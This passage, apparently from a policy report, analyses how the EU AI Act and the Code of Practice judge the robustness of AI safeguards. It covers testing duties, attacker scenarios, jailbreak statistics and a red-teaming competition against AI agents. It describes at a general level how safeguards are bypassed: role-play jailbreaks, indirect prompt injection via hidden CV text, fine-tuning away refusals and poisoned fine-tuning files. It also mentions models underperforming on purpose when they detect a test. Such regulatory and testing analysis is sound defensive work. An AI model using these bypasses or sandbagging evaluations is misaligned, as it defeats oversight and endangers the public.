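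The protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art", so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve, without any change to the law. The Act's wording for high-risk systems is slightly different. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, a qualifier that Article 55 omits. The difference could mean that a provider of a model with systemic risk must adopt a better attack method before the whole field has accepted it, or it could be loose drafting.

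The two phrases are in some tension. A fixed protocol makes results comparable but would miss attacks tailored to a particular defence, like those of Tramèr and co-workers. A provider can satisfy both by standardising the procedure and the reporting while leaving testers free to invent attacks.

"Conducting and documenting adversarial testing" creates two duties, so a provider that tests thoroughly but keeps no record is in breach. The requirement sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider that finds its safeguards fail in 20% of attempts, and records this, has met this part of it.

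The Act requires testing "of the model", but safeguards such as input filters belong to the system around it. Attacking the bare model shows what a thief with a copy of the weights could get out of it, while attacking the finished product shows what a customer could get. A provider needs both results to know its systemic risk, particularly if it offers the model through its own chatbot and also sells developers direct access.

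Finally, the testing must aim at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to such things as public health and safety. Help with making a biological weapon is an obvious candidate. A chatbot that gives the right dose of a medicine when the question is spelled correctly, but the wrong dose when it contains a typing error, is clearly not robust and could hurt someone. However, a regulator could bring this failure under Article 55 only by showing that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. That would be difficult, because much weaker models make the same mistake.

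Recital 114 adds detail about when to test and who should do it. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but don't create duties of their own. The recital envisages evaluation "in particular" before the provider first places the model on the market, and adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A provider that uses only its own staff for testing can therefore cite the recital in its defence, although the Commission could argue from "as appropriate" that a particular risk called for external testers. The recital also envisages continuous assessment and measures throughout the model's lifecycle, not only before launch.

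### Mitigation, incidents and cybersecurity

Article 55 addresses the robustness of safeguards mainly through point (b). The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its wording, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The risks may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. A refusal that anyone can bypass with a short role-play does little to mitigate risk, so a provider that relies on refusals has to consider whether they withstand such attempts. This is an inference from the word "mitigate". Point (b) doesn't specify how much risk may remain, and the Code of Practice has to supply most of the detail about safeguards.

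Point (c) deals with serious incidents after release. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike the much longer Article 15(5), it doesn't list attacks such as poisoning or adversarial examples. Cybersecurity matters for safeguards especially because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and train away its refusals, even if the provider has tested it thoroughly for jailbreaks.

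The Act now has a more demanding rule for safeguards, but only for two kinds of output. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. According to a recital of the AI Omnibus, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when people try to get round them in foreseeable ways.

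Compliance with this ban depends on results, so if the same simple prompt repeatedly produces a forbidden image, the provider cannot show compliance merely with records of its red-teaming. The provider may not be responsible under the ban for a fine-tuning attack, which would probably count as significant technical modification. The ban doesn't set a numerical threshold either, but the phrase "reliably prevent" comes closer to a robustness requirement for safeguards than anything in Article 55.

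### When the model is part of a high-risk system

Suppose a software company uses another developer's model with systemic risk to build a tool that ranks job applications. The company is the provider of a high-risk system and will have to comply with Article 15. The developer remains the provider of the model and must comply with Article 55. Recital 114 confirms that the model provider's duties apply whether the model stands alone or is embedded in a system or product.

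If an applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first, that is an indirect prompt injection. The software company must deal with it under Article 15(5) if the applicant counts as an unauthorised third party. The model developer must test for prompt injection only to the extent that it contributes to systemic risk, and an unfair shortlist at one employer would not count as one. Even excellent evidence that the developer's model refuses to help with weapons doesn't show whether the ranking changes when someone saves the same CV in a different layout. The software company has to test that itself, on a model it did not train and may be able to access only through an interface.

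Two provisions are meant to help companies that build on another developer's model. Article 53(1)(b), which has applied since August 2025, requires the developer to give these companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, though the developer can still protect its trade secrets. Article 25(4), as amended by the AI Omnibus, also requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines.

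When a company turns another provider's finished system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to share known limitations and failure modes and to give targeted access for testing. This obligation doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and a company that ignored it would then have to meet Article 15 with less help.

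A company that makes both the model and the system has both sets of duties. In that case, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, generally supervises the system too, except in areas such as critical infrastructure and products covered by Annex I.

### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 55(2), a provider can show that it complies by relying on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, by following a harmonised standard, or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

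A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard covered adversarial testing but not cybersecurity, the provider would still have to prove that it met the cybersecurity duty. A code of practice gives no such presumption, as a recital of the AI Omnibus confirms. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy. A provider can then use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission has more freedom to disagree than it would if the provider had followed a harmonised standard.

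A provider that takes the third route can choose its own methods, such as combining formal proofs for a small filter with red-teaming of the model behind it. But it has to persuade the Commission that these methods are adequate, without agreed criteria for judging them.

Following a harmonised standard would be the compliance route with the strongest legal effect, but none appears to exist for Article 55 as of early December 2026. Under the Act, general-purpose models that follow a suitable standard are presumed to conform once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission chose to try out the Code of Practice first and delayed the launch of standards for these models.

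The standards now being drafted are for high-risk systems. The Commission's standardisation request is framed around these systems, and the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the drafts of the responsible committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, in the same terms. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, were also running late with this work. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The Commission must still review the published standards before their references can appear in the Official Journal, according to a second European Commission *General FAQ*.

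The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developing (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

No official "standardised protocol" exists for adversarial testing. The ISO/IEC 24029 series does not supply one for text generators, so providers must assemble their own from the Code, published research and their own practice. Two providers could therefore both comply with Article 55(1)(a) and still produce attack success rates that are not comparable.

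### When the duties apply

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices |

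Article 15 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products from August 2027. The Council gave final approval to the postponement on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 15 would first have applied. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

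The duties for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, although they had no harmonised standards. The schedule probably held partly because the providers of these models already had a code of practice to follow and are few compared with the makers of high-risk systems. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

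In December 2026, the testing duty in Article 55 applies, but the Act's robustness requirement in Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. Some systems may remain exempt from Article 15 for much longer. A company that places a recruitment tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same version indefinitely without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended text does not settle whether replacing a tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer one counts as a significant change, so it is unclear whether a tool updated this way would have to comply.

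## When does the Code of Practice count a safety mitigation as robust?

The Code of Practice gives much more detail than Article 55 on how to test and judge safeguards, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for how robust they must be. A safeguard is robust enough if the model's systemic risks are acceptable with it in place. The model's developer sets the criteria for "acceptable", describes the attackers it expects and makes the first decision on whether the model passes.

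### Status and signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. As the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, the Code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to some.

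The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta had announced by 1 August 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta and two large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the Commission's list. The Commission also lets providers without systemic-risk models sign the safety chapter, so a company on the list may not have such a model.

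The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, though the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Meta, which has not signed the Code, would need to show compliance by other means.

### The wording of Measure 5.1

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations and has a single measure. Measure 5.1, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires Signatories to implement mitigations that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking. Signatories must take into account how they release and distribute the model.

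The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a mitigation that fails too easily under attack is not "appropriate", whatever its other merits. The two attacks that Measure 5.1 names are only examples. The measure doesn't mention prompt injection, but if hidden instructions on a web page could make an AI agent carry out large-scale hacking, the developer would have to consider that attack too.

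The measure's examples of mitigations include refusals, filters, access limits, cleaning the training data, giving other companies tools to reduce the risk, and techniques that provide quantitative safety guarantees. These mitigations fail in different ways, so a single test of robustness would not cover them all. A jailbreak may get past a refusal, an answer written in code may get past an output filter, and someone with the weights may fine-tune the model to restore knowledge that the developer removed from the training data.

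The Code doesn't define "sufficiently", so the word's meaning has to come from the purpose of the mitigations. According to Commitment 5, that purpose is to keep the model's systemic risks acceptable under Commitment 4. A Signatory therefore has to work through the Code's whole risk assessment to find out whether a refusal or a filter is robust enough.

### Risk scenarios and tiers

The process starts with a Safety and Security Framework, in which the Signatory describes how it will assess and reduce risk. The Signatory has to approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

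The Signatory then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Appendix 1 lists possible sources of these risks, including "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". A Signatory should therefore consider weak safeguards when it identifies the risks, before it chooses how to reduce them.

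For each risk, the Signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a few people with no laboratory training might use the model to plan the production of a toxin. In another, a well-funded group that includes a biologist and a machine-learning engineer might do so. Both are plausible, but the second group would be much better at getting past a safeguard, so the choice of scenario affects every later test.

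Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. Signatories must define the tiers by what a model can do, although they may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For biological risk, a lower tier might be the ability to explain textbook material, and a higher one the ability to guide a novice through steps that normally need an expert. A filter in front of the model doesn't change what the model itself can do, so the model stays in the same tier if the tiers are defined only by capability. The Framework describes in general terms which mitigations each tier requires.

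The Signatory must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a cell in a risk matrix. A Signatory can therefore complete the procedure without giving a probability that its safeguards will fail.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

Under Measure 3.2, Signatories run model evaluations that are at least state of the art. These can include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing has to be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

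These evaluations must meet the stricter rules of Appendix 3 before release. Their results should be accurate in the test setting, indicate how the model would behave outside it, and be reproducible by others. A jailbreak test, for example, could use a large enough sample of attacks and repeat them with stronger prompts or different safeguards. Signatories also run lighter checks throughout a model's life, such as whenever training reaches a certain amount of computation. These checks don't have to meet the Appendix 3 rules.

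Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including when it deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. They may give it tools or more computing time, write better prompts or fine-tune it. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the relevant scenario and test the model in the kind of setting where people will use it.

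This matching rule is the Code's closest equivalent to an attack budget for jailbreaks. It was written mainly for measuring capabilities, but Appendix 3.3 includes safeguard testing in the same evaluations, so the rule arguably applies there too. If the attackers in a scenario have six months and software that generates jailbreaks automatically, a tester who types prompts by hand for two days doesn't match them. But a Signatory whose scenario includes only unskilled attackers can match them with little effort.

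How thoroughly the safeguards need testing under Appendix 3.3 depends on how much the release decision relies on them. If a model can't help with a weapon even when it tries, the quality of its refusals hardly matters for that risk. If only an output filter makes the release acceptable, the filter needs a hard test. Signatories must take three things into account:

- **Whether the mitigations work as planned.** A filter that someone forgot to switch on in the mobile app fails without any attacker.
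- **Whether people can get round them, or already have.** Red-team results count here, and so does the record of jailbreaks against similar safeguards on earlier models.
- **How likely their effectiveness is to change.** Someone may publish a new jailbreak next month, or the provider may improve the filter.

The Code includes the likelihood of change in the assessment because a jailbreak test can become outdated within a week. A perturbation guarantee requires no such forecast, since a certificate like Cohen's stays valid indefinitely for a fixed classifier and picture. The Code gives no formula for combining the three considerations into a verdict.

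### Who does the testing

Evaluation teams under Appendix 3.4 combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing. The appendix suggests qualifications such as holding a PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or having three years of relevant work experience.

The teams must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Some developers have a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. If the public version refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a tester with access only to that version can't tell whether the model could explain it without the safeguard. Testing the helpful-only version shows how much the safeguard is preventing.

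Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. This period has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the evaluation, so the time left for attacks may be much shorter. Since the figure is an example, a Signatory could defend a shorter period for a routine test, and the AI Office could object that 20 business days was too short for a new and dangerous capability.

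Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the internal team, with two exceptions. One allows a Signatory to do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and must have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. This avoids repeating expensive tests for every small update, but it is less likely to catch changes in safeguards than changes in capabilities. Benchmarks that would reveal an improvement in biology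 might not reveal that retraining had made the model's refusals easier to bypass, and an undiscovered weakness would not count as a "known difference".

A model that was never assessed under the Code can also serve as the reference model if it was on the market before the chapter was published, the Signatory knows enough about it, and there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new model with an older one whose safeguards no external evaluator had tested.

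Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 also requires Signatories to give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest mitigations. A Signatory may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This access is also not required for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

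### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

Once the tests are complete, the Signatory compares the results with its acceptance criteria. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, which must allow for the model improving after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and people circumventing or disabling the mitigations. If testers needed three weeks to break a safeguard, for instance, the Signatory shouldn't assume that every attacker will need at least that long. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify how wide it should be.

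Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. This is stricter than the testing duty in Article 55(1)(a), which a provider can meet by recording, for example, that its safeguards fail in 20% of attempts. A Signatory with the same result can't release the model unless it explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

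### A hypothetical release decision

A hypothetical developer has a new model that, without safeguards, can guide a person with basic biology training through most of the work of producing a dangerous pathogen. Under the developer's Framework, this puts the model in a tier that is unacceptable without mitigations. The developer wants to offer the model through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. As safeguards, the developer relies on trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who opens an account.

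The risk scenario involves three people with undergraduate-level knowledge of biology, a few thousand euros and six months. They can use any jailbreak published online and can try to open several accounts.

A developer has to attack its safeguards together, as well as test each one separately, because their failures probably aren't independent. Suppose that refusals fail in 10% of attacks and that the filters miss 5% of the harmful answers they receive. If the two failures were independent, an attack would get through both safeguards 0.5% of the time. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model's refusals may also produce a disguised answer that gets past the filter, so a combined test might find that 2% of attacks succeed.

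Attackers can raise their chance of success above that figure by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% after 5 attempts and 87% after 100. If the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, attackers need 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. The account checks are therefore as important as the success rate, and testers should try to open those 20 accounts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the formula may underestimate their chance of success.

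On the other hand, to build a weapon, the people in the scenario would need many correct answers, in the right order, and would have to notice the wrong ones. The most useful evidence would come from an end-to-end exercise in which comparable participants work through a harmless stand-in for the task. One group would have only the internet, another the protected model, and a third the helpful-only version under secure conditions. If the second group did no better than the first while the third did much better, the safeguards would be removing most of the danger. Experts would also have to attack the protected model, because a single expert could publish a jailbreak that novices could copy.

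| Safeguard | Evidence that would support release through the API | What happens if the developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Experts with realistic time and tools rarely obtain useful help, including over long conversations | Anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train them away |
| Input and output filters | The filters catch harmful material in other languages, in code and split across several requests | Users can run the model without them |
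| Account checks | Testers who lose one account have difficulty opening another | There are no accounts to check |

If the API also lets customers fine-tune the model, the testers need to attack the fine-tuning service too. They might mix a few harmful examples into an innocent-looking training file and check whether the developer notices. If the API doesn't offer fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning is mainly a risk if someone steals the weights, so the case for release also depends on keeping the weights secure.

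With results like these, the developer could justify a release through the API. It might add a safety margin by giving its testers more time than the attackers in the scenario could spend, and by admitting only vetted biology users at first. It would also need to watch for new jailbreaks and be able to tighten the filters quickly. If someone later published a reliable jailbreak, the justification would no longer hold, but the developer could restrict access while it worked on a fix.

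The same evidence would not justify releasing the weights. Two of the three safeguards run on the developer's servers and wouldn't be released with the model. The refusals would, but the tests measured only how well they resist prompts, not further training. An attacker could make unlimited attempts without anyone watching, and the developer could no longer update the safeguards or recall the copies. Measure 5.1 covers this difference by requiring Signatories to take the release strategy into account.

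To release the weights, the developer would need evidence about the model itself. The developer might remove the dangerous material from the training data, then have experts try to restore the ability by fine-tuning the model with the data and computing power that attackers could obtain. If the experts failed, safety would depend much less on safeguards.

The Code leaves the developer some room to argue that its release would add little danger because somebody else has already released an equally capable model, since Signatories may consider what other models on the market can do. But the acceptance decision is about the risks "stemming from the model", and if every developer pointed to the others, no one would have to hold back a dangerous model. The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6, on security, if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, but Commitment 5 contains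 no such exemption.

### No attacker budget for jailbreaks

The Code is much more precise about people who steal a model than about people who jailbreak it. Signatories must protect against "non-state external threats", among others. The glossary defines these as attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million. They have major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

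The Code of Practice gives no such description for jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks. It also sets no maximum attack success rate, no minimum number of attempts and no rule for deciding when an answer counts as harmful. A Signatory has to derive all of this from its own scenarios.

A jailbreak test that followed the example in Appendix 3.4, with four evaluators working for 20 business days, would take fewer than four person-months. That could be a tenth of the effort expected from a thief under the Code, since ten people working for four months put in 40 person-months. A Signatory can still test its refusals for longer.

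One could justify the gap by arguing that theft and jailbreaking are different problems. A thief has to break into the company, and a skilled group might attack any leading developer in much the same way. A jailbreaker already has access as a customer, and the skill needed depends on the harm. Someone who wants to manipulate voters may need thousands of successful requests, while someone building a weapon may need only a few dozen good answers, so a single budget for both would make little sense.

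But this is a reason to have several budgets rather than none. The Code already names four compulsory risks, and the glossary could describe a typical attacker for each. Without such descriptions, two Signatories with equally dangerous models can test against very different attackers and both conclude that their safeguards are "sufficiently robust".

The Code limits Signatories' choice, however. Their evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what leading providers already accept as best practice. They must also explain to the AI Office how their mitigations satisfy Measure 5.1. Signatories also accept, under one of the Code's recitals, that the text should be read in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A scenario that left out obvious attackers to make a test easier would be hard to defend on that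 reading.

### The arguments over flexible wording

The Code's flexible wording, like the Profile's, doesn't go out of date as attacks improve. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the Code's focus on what safety measures should achieve instead of on specific methods, because the technology changes so quickly. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, also praised the additional flexibility in the final text.

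Fixed numbers can also encourage bad tests. If the Code allowed an attack success rate of 1%, a company could meet the limit by improving its safeguards or, more cheaply, by hiring weaker attackers. With this problem in mind, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues aimed in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to avoid unnecessary metrics and make the measures hard to circumvent. They had already removed the previous draft's key performance indicators, several of them because companies could have satisfied the indicator without achieving its purpose. One was based on the engineering hours spent on elicitation.

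The first argument against flexibility is that it makes compliance less predictable. Bitkom, the industry association that welcomed the freedom to choose methods, also complained in July 2025 that the Code's testing duties were very extensive but vaguely worded, and wanted them revised (Bitkom, 2025). These positions are compatible, because a company may want to choose its own method and still want to know in advance what result would satisfy the regulator.

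Vague wording also makes enforcement harder. The AI Office can easily establish that a Signatory ran no jailbreak tests, but to show that a Signatory's tests were too weak, it has to argue about which attackers were realistic, how well the testers matched them and how much risk was acceptable. The Signatory knows far more about all of these, and under commercial pressure it could use that advantage to test against the weakest plausible attacker.

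The wording also matters to businesses that build on general-purpose models. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared these models to car engines, which regulators check instead of separately certifying each car that contains one. On this view, the Code provides assurance for the thousands of applications built on a model. But a business can rely on "sufficiently robust" the way a carmaker relies on an engine certificate only if it knows which attacks the developer tried and how often they worked.

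As with the Profile, the need for flexibility is a reason to leave out a fixed success rate, but not a definition of the attacker. Defining the attacker would also make cheating harder, because a company could no longer choose a weak one. The Code already defines the EUR 1 million thief, even though that definition will need updating too.

### What changed after the March 2025 draft

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, after each of the first two had received more than 300 submissions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt. The draft contained 16 safety and security commitments. The final version reduced these to ten and shortened the text, but strengthened the wording on the robustness of safeguards.

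| Point | March 2025 draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards | Proportionate and state of the art | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure |
| Attacks named in the measure on safeguards | None | Fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking |
| Testing of safeguards | Consider their effectiveness and robustness in the risk analysis | Assess them under attack, taking account of three considerations |
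| Safety margin | In numbers where possible | Appropriate for the risk |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Several team members must each meet at least one criterion | The criteria are indicative |
| Protection against theft | At least level SL3 on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation | A goal set by the Signatory, covering at least the attackers the Code names |

In the safety section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, robustness appeared mainly in a recital and in the commitment on risk analysis. The recital named human red-teaming, automated red-teaming and public rewards for finding vulnerabilities as ways to assess it. The measures on safeguards didn't mention attacks. The final text moves the robustness requirement into Measure 5.1, which Signatories commit to implementing.

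The final text also makes the rule on elicitation clearer by treating the realistic abilities of misuse actors as the minimum for testers to match. Under the draft, testers were also meant to match these abilities, but an added statement that some misuse actors might be unable to bring out everything a model can do could have been taken by a company as permission to test less.

Other changes reduced what Signatories have to specify. Under the draft, they had to use best efforts to express safety margins in numbers where possible, but the final Code leaves this out. Their Frameworks also had to describe the conditions under which mitigations could foreseeably fail. The final Code requires Frameworks to include only a high-level description of the mitigations for each tier, and Signatories report the mitigations' limitations separately for each model. Companies had already become harder to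 compare when the third draft dropped the second draft's requirement that all Signatories define their risk tiers on a fixed and comparable scale.

Industry got part of what it wanted on evaluators. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a set of comments in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that qualified external assessors were scarce and that the Act allowed providers to test internally. It asked the drafters to make external assessment optional and remove detailed requirements on staff qualifications. The final Code made the qualifications indicative and kept external evaluation as the rule, but narrowed the task from assessing systemic risk as a whole to evaluating the model.

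The chairs responsible for the safety chapter acknowledged, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the drafting had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They also expected the Commission to take further steps for the rules to succeed. One obvious step would be guidance on Measure 5.1, but as of early December 2026 the AI Office appears to have published none on how robust a safeguard must be. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently and could agree on typical attackers for each risk. In the meantime, companies can use unofficial templates, such as an example framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The framework is based mainly on the Code and has a section on the effectiveness of mitigations, but METR cautions that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

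## What can adversarial testing show?

Adversarial testing can prove that a safeguard fails, because one working jailbreak is enough. It can also measure how much time, skill and access a particular group of attackers needed. Unlike a certificate such as Cohen's, it cannot rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a test can support a defence only by failing to show that it is broken. Such a failure is still evidence, and testers can quantify it if their attempts meet certain conditions.

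### Zero successes in 3,000 attempts

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a chatbot and none succeeds. Assume for now that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that no attempt affects another. The probability that all 3,000 fail is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. If p were 0.1%, this would be about 5%, and a larger p would make it even less likely that every attempt failed. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the 95% upper bound on p is roughly 3/n when none of n attempts succeeds.

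The bound is not an estimate of p. The true rate could be zero or 0.09%, and the test can't tell these apart.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. If testers fail in all n of their attempts, the chance that attackers succeed at least once in m attempts could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(m/n) without contradicting the test at the 95% level.

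| Attempts by testers, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To bring the attackers' chance of success down to 5%, the testers would need about 58 unsuccessful attempts for every attempt the attackers will make. That is feasible if the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, but much harder if thousands of people can attack a public chatbot for months.

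### Why real attempts are not independent

Cohen's certificate also relies on sampling, but a computer draws the random noise, so the samples are independent. Red-teamers usually try many versions of an idea instead of drawing prompts at random. If the 3,000 attempts were 100 versions each of 30 ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 30 independent trials. The upper bound would then be almost 10% instead of 0.1%.

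An adaptive attacker uses the safeguard's responses to change the next attempt. This attacker may be far more likely to succeed on the thousandth try than on the first, so there is no single probability of success per attempt to estimate. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, and the next person may succeed immediately.

Differences in skill between attackers cause another problem. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 always gets through and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the formula gives an attacker picked at random a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 tries, when the actual chance is 0.1%. The formula greatly overstates the danger from a typical attacker until the skilled one publishes the method. After that, everyone can use it, and the formula greatly understates the danger. A red team of 50 people would have only about a 5%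 chance of including one of these skilled attackers.

The 0.1% bound therefore applies to attacks like those the testers made. Anyone who uses it to justify a release also has to argue that future attackers will resemble the testers, which can't be shown with a statistical formula.

### Two public competitions

Public competitions bring in more people and more ideas than a company's own red team. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings.

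More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on all the forbidden behaviours. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper divides by user sessions instead and reports an average of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect prompt injections. The 3.4% and 12.7% figures come from the same competition, so an attack success rate means little unless the tester states the denominator.

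The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one query per forbidden behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. But real attackers can do the same, and they may use attacks developed on older models against a new one.

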